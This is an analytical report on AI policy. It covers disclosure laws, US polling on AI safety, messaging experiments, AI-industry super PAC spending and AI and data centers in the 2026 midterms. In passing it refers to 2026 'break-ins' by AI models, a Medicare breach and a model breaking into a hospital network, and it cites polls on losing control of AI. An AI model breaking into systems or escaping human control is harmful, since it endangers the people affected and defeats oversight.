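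The best-known disclosure program is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial plants in the United States must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures under each plant's name. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the first set of figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it was published in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose stock fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade.

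Some of the reported reduction may not have happened. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared plants' reports with readings from government air monitors. For lead and nitric acid, companies reported large drops that did not match the readings. Stricter air pollution law also took effect in the 1990s, so the real reductions can't all be credited to disclosure.

Water customers are in a position closer to that of voters, because they generally can't switch to another company. From the late 1990s, a federal rule required water utilities to report contaminants to their customers each year, and the larger ones had to mail the report to every household. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) found that these larger utilities in Massachusetts reduced their violations by 30 to 44 percent. Since they had little risk of losing customers, the utilities were probably responding to complaints and political pressure,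 or trying to avoid them.

Later research has cast doubt on other famous successes. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that when Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades, hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the data and found the same drop in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak before the policy began had made the later years look better by comparison.

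Under the disclosure regimes with the best evidence behind them, people could see which plant or utility was responsible and compare its number with the previous year's. The AI laws only partly allow this. Safety frameworks and model reports carry the company's name, but each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, so readers can't easily rank the companies. Incident data would be easier to compare, but states remove the names from it.

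### Who reads the documents, and who can act

Hardly any voters will read a safety framework, but disclosure can still work, as it does with pollution data that hardly anyone reads in raw form. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make, such as which stock to sell. The likely readers of AI safety documents are researchers, journalists, rival developers, insurers and government lawyers, who can pass on the important parts to people who would never open the documents.

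Publication also has a legal effect that doesn't depend on voters. Under all three state laws, a large developer that publishes a framework and then breaks it can be fined, so the framework becomes an enforceable promise. For example, if a company promised that outside testers would examine every model before release, then skipped that step to beat a competitor, a state could sue. This could lead companies to promise less in their frameworks.

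Only the attorney general can bring that lawsuit. New York's and Illinois's laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, and California lets only its attorney general seek the penalty. Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, which gives the public some power over enforcement. But to use it, voters would need to know which incidents developers had reported and what the attorney general did about them. They would hear about a lawsuit, because courts are public, but if the attorney general decided not to pursue a violation, they probably wouldn't hear about it.

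## How much do voters care about AI safety, and what changes that?

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but few rank AI among the issues that matter most. The share who do rose from 7 percent to 21 percent on one pollster's list between December 2025 and October 2026, with most of the increase after August. Campaigners have run experiments to learn which warnings about AI make people act, but none has yet shown an effect on votes.

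### Three measures of concern

Polls about AI measure three different things, and the results are far apart.

- Agreement is whether people support a policy that the pollster describes to them. In 2025 Gallup asked adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty percent said it should, and 9 percent preferred speed.
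- Prompted importance is how much an issue matters to people once the pollster has named it. In May 2026, 40 percent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent said very urgent, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).
- Unprompted importance is whether people bring the issue up themselves. For AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), adults listed up to five priorities for the government in their own words. About 7 in 10 listed an economic issue, 44 percent immigration and 41 percent health care. Gallup's long-running version asks for the most important problem facing the country. In 2025, computers and technology of every kind rarely made up more than 1 percent of the answers.

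A voter can seem alarmed about AI safety in one poll and indifferent in another, depending on the question. Suppose a nurse agrees, when a pollster asks, that AI developers should have to test their models and that this is urgent. If the pollster instead asks what the government should work on, she lists rent, her mother's insurance and the local schools. Her answers are consistent, but only her answers to the questions about AI show that she is concerned about it.

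This gap appears even within a single survey. In October 2026, Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives, asked people to choose from a list the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Navigator's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI, but only 21 percent chose AI as one of their five issues. At least two-thirds of the people who wanted more regulation therefore left AI off their list.

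Nothing on a ballot paper reminds voters about AI, so unprompted importance is probably the best guide to what they have in mind when voting. Prompted importance better predicts what would happen if a campaign raised the issue, because an advertisement prompts voters much as a pollster does. But when a pollster asks about one issue at a time, almost any worry looks widespread. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about a series of possible harms from AI. According to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), 71 percent worried about permanent job losses, 77 percent about political chaos, two-thirds about people replacing human relationships with AI companions, and 61 percent about electricity use. These figures don't show which worry a candidate should raise to win votes.

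### What people agree with

Several sponsors of AI polls want more regulation, and sponsors usually influence the questions, but pollsters with no obvious stake get similar answers. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, favors a cautious approach to deploying AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The pollsters with no obvious stake include the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania and the two firms, one Democratic and one Republican, that conducted the survey in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The Economist and YouGov asked about the pace of development, as did AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. Their results appear in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing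 too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, in Axios | 18–21 July 2023, 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
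| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
| The Economist and YouGov, in Tech Newsday | May 2026, Americans | How fast is AI developing? | 71% too fast |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | September 2026, adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
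| Navigator Research | 1–5 October 2026, Americans | More regulation of AI, or less? | 66% more, 12% less |

The questions in the table differ too much to show a trend, but most voters already wanted caution in 2023, three years before the break-ins. Navigator asked its regulation question twice, and support rose only from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October 2026. Agreement had little room to grow, so a further rise would be unlikely to change an election.

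Wording affects poll answers a good deal. In September 2025, Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for technology regulation, sponsored a poll of 2,000 adults, the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). It asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, and gave examples such as developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. Sixty-three percent said yes. But the question includes frightening examples, and a person who thinks the danger is merely possible should also say yes.

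The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on its development until it is proven safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in which most wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted to stop it completely. These results don't necessarily conflict, since someone could support a temporary pause but oppose a complete stop. Most respondents to the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed down too.

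Gallup's question is better because it mentions the possible downsides of safety rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a foundation that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. The foundation had no obvious reason to make the public look cautious, so the survey's 80 percent figure is more convincing than a similar one from a group that campaigns for regulation.

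Agreement on "more regulation" also does not settle who should regulate. In Fox News' December poll, 28 percent of voters chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Navigator let people choose three regulators from a different list. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48 percent, while a new federal agency got 33 percent and AI companies 21 percent. A legislator could not tell from these answers whether voters would prefer the MONITOR Act's federal regulator or the private auditors in the White House accord.

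Some pollsters ask about votes directly. In September 2026, nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University that they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The answers still mostly measure agreement with stricter guardrails, because the candidates in the question differ only on AI, while real candidates differ on many issues.

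### AI rises as a priority

Navigator's list of priorities is the clearest evidence that AI came to matter more to voters in 2026. The share of people who put AI in their top five was 7 percent in December 2025, 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. No other issue on the list grew as much over the year. Each wave covers about 1,000 people, according to the method note in Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 05.07.2026* (2026). With samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points between December and October, so the 14-point rise is almost certainly real.

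In October, about as many respondents chose AI as one of their five priorities as chose crime or taxes, which candidates talk about in every election. But 61 percent chose inflation, 44 percent chose jobs and the economy, and 41 percent chose health care. Choosing AI as one of five priorities is also much easier than basing a vote on it. If everyone used all five choices, AI received about 4 percent of them.

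AI gained 4 points in the eight months to August and then 10 points in about two months. During those two months, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The midterm campaign and the fight over data centers were also under way. Since all this happened at once, the polls can't show how much each event contributed.

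Data centers may explain part of the rise. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports that 32 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their community in December 2025 and 58 percent did in September 2026. Someone who picked "AI" from Navigator's list could have been thinking of her electricity bill. (Exit polls give some evidence on which of these issues affected votes.)

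In October, Navigator also asked people for their top two concerns about AI. Safety and security came first, at 44 percent, ahead of the economy and the effects on society, at 35 percent each. But the safety option combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so someone worried about scams would choose the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

AI became a higher priority for voters while their opinion of it improved. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 42 percent viewed AI favorably and 51 percent unfavorably in September, compared with 46 and 45 percent in October. AI rose 5 points as a priority over the same weeks. A candidate who interprets AI's rising priority as hostility to the technology may therefore misread voters, more than half of whom use AI every week.

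### Do people fear losing control of AI?

AI safety campaigners disagree about whether ordinary voters worry about losing control of AI systems, or can be persuaded to. Some doubters cite a fall in concern from 67 percent to 36 percent over two years, a figure they attribute to the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to build public concern about AI. Seismic's survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), covered more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe.

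The fall is doubtful, though. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites the same Seismic report and a 2023 British government survey as evidence that concern about loss of control is holding steady at around 60 percent. Trippenbach and Scala both work at Seismic. Both claims can't be right if they describe answers to the same question. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so the 67 percent presumably comes from an earlier survey, which may have used other wording or covered other countries.

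American polls from 2026 show no collapse in concern either. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Respondents were asked about the issue rather than raising it themselves, and few people would say that human control doesn't matter, but the figure would probably have been lower if the public dismissed losing control of AI as science fiction.

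Some campaigners report that voters will discuss AI safety in person. In the spring of 2026, one volunteer canvassed for Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The volunteer told voters that "we could lose control over" AI and that its developers don't know how it works. About 90 percent of the voters stayed for the whole conversation. The volunteer had canvassed for roughly 160 hours since 2020 and had never seen that with any other issue.

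Skeptics replied that these voters may have meant ordinary misuse. A woman whose employer uses AI to set her shifts could sincerely say that people are losing control of AI without imagining a system that acts against everyone's wishes. The volunteer answered that a candidate only needs voters to be alarmed by companies moving too fast with systems they don't understand, even if those voters don't share a theory of extinction.

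The canvassing is weak evidence because people who stop to read a campaign flyer are not typical voters, and the volunteer judged the results. The CBS poll is more useful because it had separate questions about AI models acting on their own to harm people and about people using models to harm others. Most adults worried about both, but more worried about misuse. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. had people rate 16 worries about AI, and they rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control highest. All three involve people using AI against other people. So the skeptics are probably right that misuse worries voters more, but fear of the systems themselves is also common.

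People with practical worries about AI can also have a larger fear of it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told AP reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

### Which messages move people?

Researchers have tested messages about AI in at least three large studies. Each measured something different.

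Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a common fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. The experiments show that campaigners can warn about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. But people can be concerned about many things at once, and the experiments did not test whether the two issues compete for advertising money or legislators' time, which are much more limited.

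Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They used a method called maximum difference scaling.

1. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.
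2. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling.
3. The researchers scored each message by how often people picked it as most or least compelling, and averaged the scores for each theme.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

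The method forces people to choose, so they can't call every message important. But it only ranks the messages against each other. Without a control group that saw no messages, the results can't show whether even the winning message would lead anyone to act. A theme's score also depends on how well the researchers wrote its three messages. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. A poorly written message could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way.

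Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the score is low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they took these explanations from studies of other subjects and did not test them on AI.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action in a trial published in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index that compares the harms with each other, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention.

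Extinction came last in both studies, and the result is more believable because the countries and methods differed. The evidence on jobs is less clear. They came first in the American ranking but scored well below environmental harms in Britain. The American study didn't include an environmental theme, so jobs might have ranked below it there too. In its focus groups, people who worried about their jobs often saw retraining as their own responsibility and didn't connect the worry to politics. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, planned experiments in both countries. An American version of the British trial would show whether its result holds for the voters who elect Congress.

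Turnout at protests seems to fit these results. The campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to a protest in London in February 2026, its largest up to then. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single data center in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, so comparing the two numbers exaggerates the difference in concern.

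None of the six themes in the American study fits the break-ins of 2026. The Medicare breach was an example of lost control, but it was also a specific event with a date and a victim. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example of it, so a message about the breach could do much better than one about extinction. The researchers did their fieldwork eight months before the breach, so their ranking can't show whether it would.

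### From a message to a vote

Participants in Social Change Lab's trial signed the petition minutes after reading about AI, but a voter may hear a message in September and vote in November. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber and colleagues randomized when and where Texas governor Rick Perry's television ads ran in 2006. The ads raised his support substantially at first, but most of the effect faded within about a week. The effect of messages about AI may last longer because news about AI keeps reinforcing it, or it may fade just as quickly.

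Even a lasting change in concern might not change votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer. One exception they found was when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and opponents worked hard to find persuadable voters. Polls suggest that opposing all AI safety rules might be such a position. Persuasion also works better in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose, so the Bores campaign was a more promising place to talk about AI than most general elections.

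It is also uncertain whether people who become active over AI's effects on jobs or children would support rules for frontier developers. Trippenbach and colleagues think they might. For example, a scandal over a chatbot and a teenager's suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this to how separate campaigns about air quality and wildlife merged into a single environmental policy agenda. But they admit that legislators could stop at something shallow, such as an age limit for chatbots.

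California has shown that the issues can stay separate. In 2025 it passed one law on companion chatbots, after reports of suicides among teenagers who had used them, and another, SB 53, for frontier developers. The chatbot law doesn't address harms such as a model breaking into a hospital's network. Rules to protect jobs could be just as narrow. The jobs issue might even divide the coalition, because a strict limit on frontier development could eliminate jobs in the short run at companies that build data centers and sell AI services.

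Researchers could test whether messages about jobs or children also build support for frontier safety rules. They could show some people such a message and others nothing, then ask everyone a few weeks later about a rule that helps with neither issue, such as a duty to report a model's break-in within 72 hours. If the people who saw the message were no more likely to support the rule or to rank it above other issues, campaigners for frontier safety would have to make their own case to voters.

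## What did campaign money on AI achieve in the 2026 US elections?

Campaign money on AI probably changed few, if any, general-election results in 2026. It may have decided some primaries, and it gave legislators reason to fear being attacked for sponsoring an AI bill. Most of the money came from two rival networks of super PACs, both with backers in the AI industry.

### The two networks

The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, which it planned to spend for and against candidates of both parties, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation under a single national standard that would preempt state laws. Its largest donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Federal Election Commission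 records reported by Gizmodo (2026). One arm of the network, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A nonprofit arm can run issue ads without naming its donors.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants transparency rules for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes preempting state laws (HR NEWS, 2026). It has an arm for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave on the condition that its money not go to elections. That condition may have little effect, because Anthropic's gifts can pay for the nonprofit's other work and free other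 donors' money for campaigns.

Leading the Future copied the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. One of Leading the Future's two leaders used to be Fairshake's spokesman.

1. Raise far more money than any one race needs.
2. Spend a large part of it against a prominent critic, and claim the credit if he loses.
3. Give smaller sums to likely winners in both parties, who may then be willing to listen.
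4. Rely on other legislators to notice what happened to the critic.

In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Afterward the head of the crypto company Coinbase said that opposing crypto was "a good way to end your career". Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026, despite more than $64 million of crypto money spent against him (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

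### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a candidate in the Manhattan primary who had co-written New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Totals based on FEC records put Public First's spending lower, at roughly $13.2 million.

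Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent and Bores had 35 percent. The attacks could have decided the race by moving just over 2 percent of voters from Bores to Lasher. But Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring incumbent, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores by letting him run as the industry's enemy.

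Even if the money caused Bores's defeat, Leading the Future gained little in policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The victory was valuable mainly as a warning to other legislators. Bores said that powerful people had wanted to make an example of him.

The campaign also caused trouble for the network's donors. The Brockmans were due to give another $25 million in early 2026, but in June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to do so. He wrote that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The public learned of this on 30 September.

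NDTV Profit links his withdrawal to anger among OpenAI's employees after the Bores race. But the money was already late by the end of March, and employees had confronted an executive about the super PAC in May, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Bores's defeat therefore can't have started the dispute, although the campaign against him may have made it worse. After the May meeting, OpenAI said that no outside political group represented its views.

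Other donors pulled back too. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. According to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into separate super PACs, without explaining why.

### What the win rates hide

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 or 42 of them won, or about 85 to 88 percent. NDTV Profit reported 41 wins with two races still uncalled. One was the Senate race in Mississippi, where Leading the Future backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. AP called it on 11 November for the Democrat, Scott Colom, who led by 4,669 votes. The final count is uncertain because NDTV Profit did not name the other race. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 of them won, or 59 percent.

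These percentages are very weak evidence of what the money achieved. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 30 percent chance. It can expect about 42 winners (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.3 = 41.6) even if its money has no effect. A network that chose harder races would back winners less often but might change more results.

Fairshake's win record depended heavily on its choice of races. It advertised 86 wins in 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

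In close general elections, a candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of the AI money did. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Leading the Future spent more than $500,000 each on Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost. Public First spent $960,000 helping Republican Rhett Marques win a primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. Democrat Manny Rutinel, who had written Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican incumbent with Public First's help, and Democrat Jared Moskowitz kept his seat in Florida with Leading the Future's support.

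The political scientist Jake Grumbach describes a national wave in which each party's candidates rise or fall together (*Transcript*, The New Republic). Democrat Scott Colom won the Senate race in Mississippi, which had not elected a Democratic senator since 1982 (Greene, 2026, *Democrat Scott Colom Wins Nail-Biter Mississippi Senate Race*). In such a year, a Republican's defeat is weak evidence that AI money failed or that voters punished her for taking it.

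Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic incumbent in Los Angeles, lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, and the wave can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC of workers and activists that started in June to oppose the industry's money, spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for her. This is only one race, though, and she may have had other advantages.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the two networks vary widely because they cover different things. One figure in the table is from TechCrunch, as cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

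| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks, congressional primaries, from FEC records | Sledge |
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries | UA.News |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, general election | Stan |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, whole midterms | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First, whole midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
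| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

Subtracting Leading the Future's primary spending from the joint figure leaves about $23 million for Public First. Public First had spent another $1.1 million on general-election races by 26 October, bringing its spending to roughly $24 million, well under half of what it says it spent. Leading the Future's primary and general-election spending came to about $37 million by the same date, $17 million less than its total.

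Much of the gap is probably spending that analysts leave out when they add up FEC reports on congressional races. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, and Public First gave $3 million to another committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for the House. The analysts' totals would also omit nonprofits' issue advertising and staff costs. On these figures, the two networks account for about $62 million of the $79 million, and smaller groups and late spending account for the rest.

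The figures for South Carolina differ for similar reasons. Leading the Future's allies did their largest general-election spending there, in support of Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

- American Mission alone spent over $2 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.
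- The highest figure, $4.8 million, adds Building the Future, a new super PAC that Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe as closely linked to the network.
- White and NDTV Profit both give about $4.1 million, and Newsweek's *Conventional Wisdom* (2026) gives $2.7 million. These are probably earlier or narrower counts, since super PACs were still reporting new spending in the last days of the campaign.

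### What money does to votes

Research gives little reason to expect campaign money to have much effect in general elections. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that the candidates' qualities stayed roughly constant. He found that changes in spending had an extremely small effect on the vote. Kalla and Broockman's estimate that campaign contact has zero effect is consistent with that result.

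Some Democrats won in 2026 with very little money. Lakesha Womack had spent $55,000 by mid-October and beat a Republican congressman in North Carolina who had spent nearly $2 million, according to *The Democrats Who Weren't Supposed to Win* (The Connector, 2026). Stories like hers show that candidates could win without much money in a wave year, but a list of winners leaves out the poorly funded candidates who lost.

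Primary voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising moves votes much more in elections for lower offices than in presidential ones, which suggests that it works best when voters don't know the candidates well. A few hundred thousand dollars in a primary for a safe seat may therefore do more than several million in a Senate race, and the primary winner is nearly certain to reach Congress.

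Leading the Future seems to have reasoned this way. In the spring it pledged $1.5 million for three Republicans in primaries for safe Republican House seats, according to Fox News. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources attribute this to fear of a public backlash, but the reason could also be that primaries were cheaper to influence.

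The results can't show whether the money changed who won. In White's count on election night, crypto and AI groups had got the outcome they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but only 72 percent of their primary money had gone to the winning side. They often won where they spent little, which is what would happen if they mostly backed front-runners.

### What money does to legislators

A super PAC can influence a legislator without changing any voter's choice. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) model interest groups that threaten to fund a politician's opponent unless the politician cooperates. If the politician gives in, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so spending records understate its influence.

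Threats of this kind are cheap because the same money can deter many legislators. Suppose 50 legislators are considering sponsoring an AI safety bill, and a network can afford to spend $8 million against each of two. Each legislator then faces a 4 percent chance of being attacked. If attacked legislators lose their seats half the time, sponsoring the bill carries a 2 percent risk of losing office. A legislator may still sponsor it if she cares about it or expects voters to reward her, but one who is only mildly interested might not.

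The 2026 results probably weakened this threat. Rutinel and Wiener, who both wrote major state AI laws, will enter the House. Brown's return showed that even a much larger sum could fail. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive group that wants this to be true. His claim is also hard to check, because bills that legislators quietly drop leave no record.

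Spending on friendly candidates has not secured reliable support either. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation after Leading the Future's advertisements helped him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails".

Donations may still help donors get meetings with officials. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the offices were told the visitors were donors. Such meetings are most useful to people who want to stop a bill, because 41 senators can block most legislation. Leading the Future also had just over $20 million left after the election and intends to spend in 2028, so it can still threaten to spend against politicians.

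### A contest between companies

Critics object that money from AI companies, on either side, replaces public control with a contest between firms. HR NEWS describes the fight as one part of the industry against another. Any company that sells AI models has an interest in who regulates them. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, but it could also gain from rules that smaller competitors find harder to meet.

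The money also supported members of Congress who will write the rules on AI. A Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and narrowly won her primary. According to Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*, all five members of that commission received unusually large support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors.

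Defenders of Public First can reply that without it, Leading the Future would have been almost unopposed. Inc. (2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance had raised only $741,777 by the end of June, while Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million. Voters still decided the elections, and a voter in Manhattan who heard from both networks could compare their arguments. Most voters already wanted caution on AI in 2023, before either network existed, so Anthropic did not create the demand for stricter rules.

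This reply works only for questions on which the companies disagree, such as whether federal law should override state law. Both networks promote AI, and neither has a reason to fund a candidate who would stop companies from training more powerful models, or to tell voters that such a choice exists. Guardrails Alliance is more independent of the companies' interests, although some of its money also comes from inside the industry. In July, a group of OpenAI employees said they would give it more than $200,000.

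## Did voters in 2026 vote on AI safety or on data centers?

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters had far more say over data centers than over AI safety, and the cost of living mattered to more of them than either. Dozens of communities voted on whether to allow data centers, but hardly anyone could vote on how developers test and release their models. The main exit poll can't show how many people cared about AI safety, because it combined AI and data centers in a single question.

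### What the exit poll measured

The research firm SSRS ran the exit poll, called the Voter Poll, for AP and six television networks. SSRS interviewed about 75,000 voters across all 50 states in the two weeks before the election, mostly online and by phone, and about 25,000 more at polling places in 15 states, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*. It then weighted the answers to match the actual vote, according to ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026).

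Fifty-six percent of voters called the issue either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23 percent) or a major factor in it (33 percent), according to NBC News' version of the results, cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. About 90 percent said the same of the cost of living, according to Times Leader's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies*, and about as many said it of government corruption, according to CBS News (2026).

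News organizations describe "the issue" differently. Nazzaro and Frazin call it data centers. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* uses "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses "AI data centers". The AP article in Times Leader reports that about a quarter of voters found "AI" crucial, which is probably the same result. A teacher who fears that AI will escape human control and a farmer who fears that a data center will drain his well could both have answered "crucial", and nobody can now tell their answers apart.

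Verasight (2026) supplied 52,414 of the interviews, or about half, from its online survey panel. Some panelists signed up through internet advertising, so the panel isn't a random sample of voters. Weighting the answers to match the election result corrects for having too many Democrats or Republicans, but not for having too many people who think about AI.

AI looks much less important when people have to choose one issue than it does in the exit poll, which let voters call any number of issues crucial. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last at 1 percent, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).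 Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, adds that some people who chose the cost of living were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

### From "crucial" to votes

Voters who called AI and data centers crucial chose Democrats over Republicans by 66 to 31 percent. They were 23 percent of the electorate, so they contributed about 8 points to the Democrats' national margin (0.23 × 35). The breakdown by sex in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) implies a total margin of about 10 points. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that AI won the election for the Democrats.

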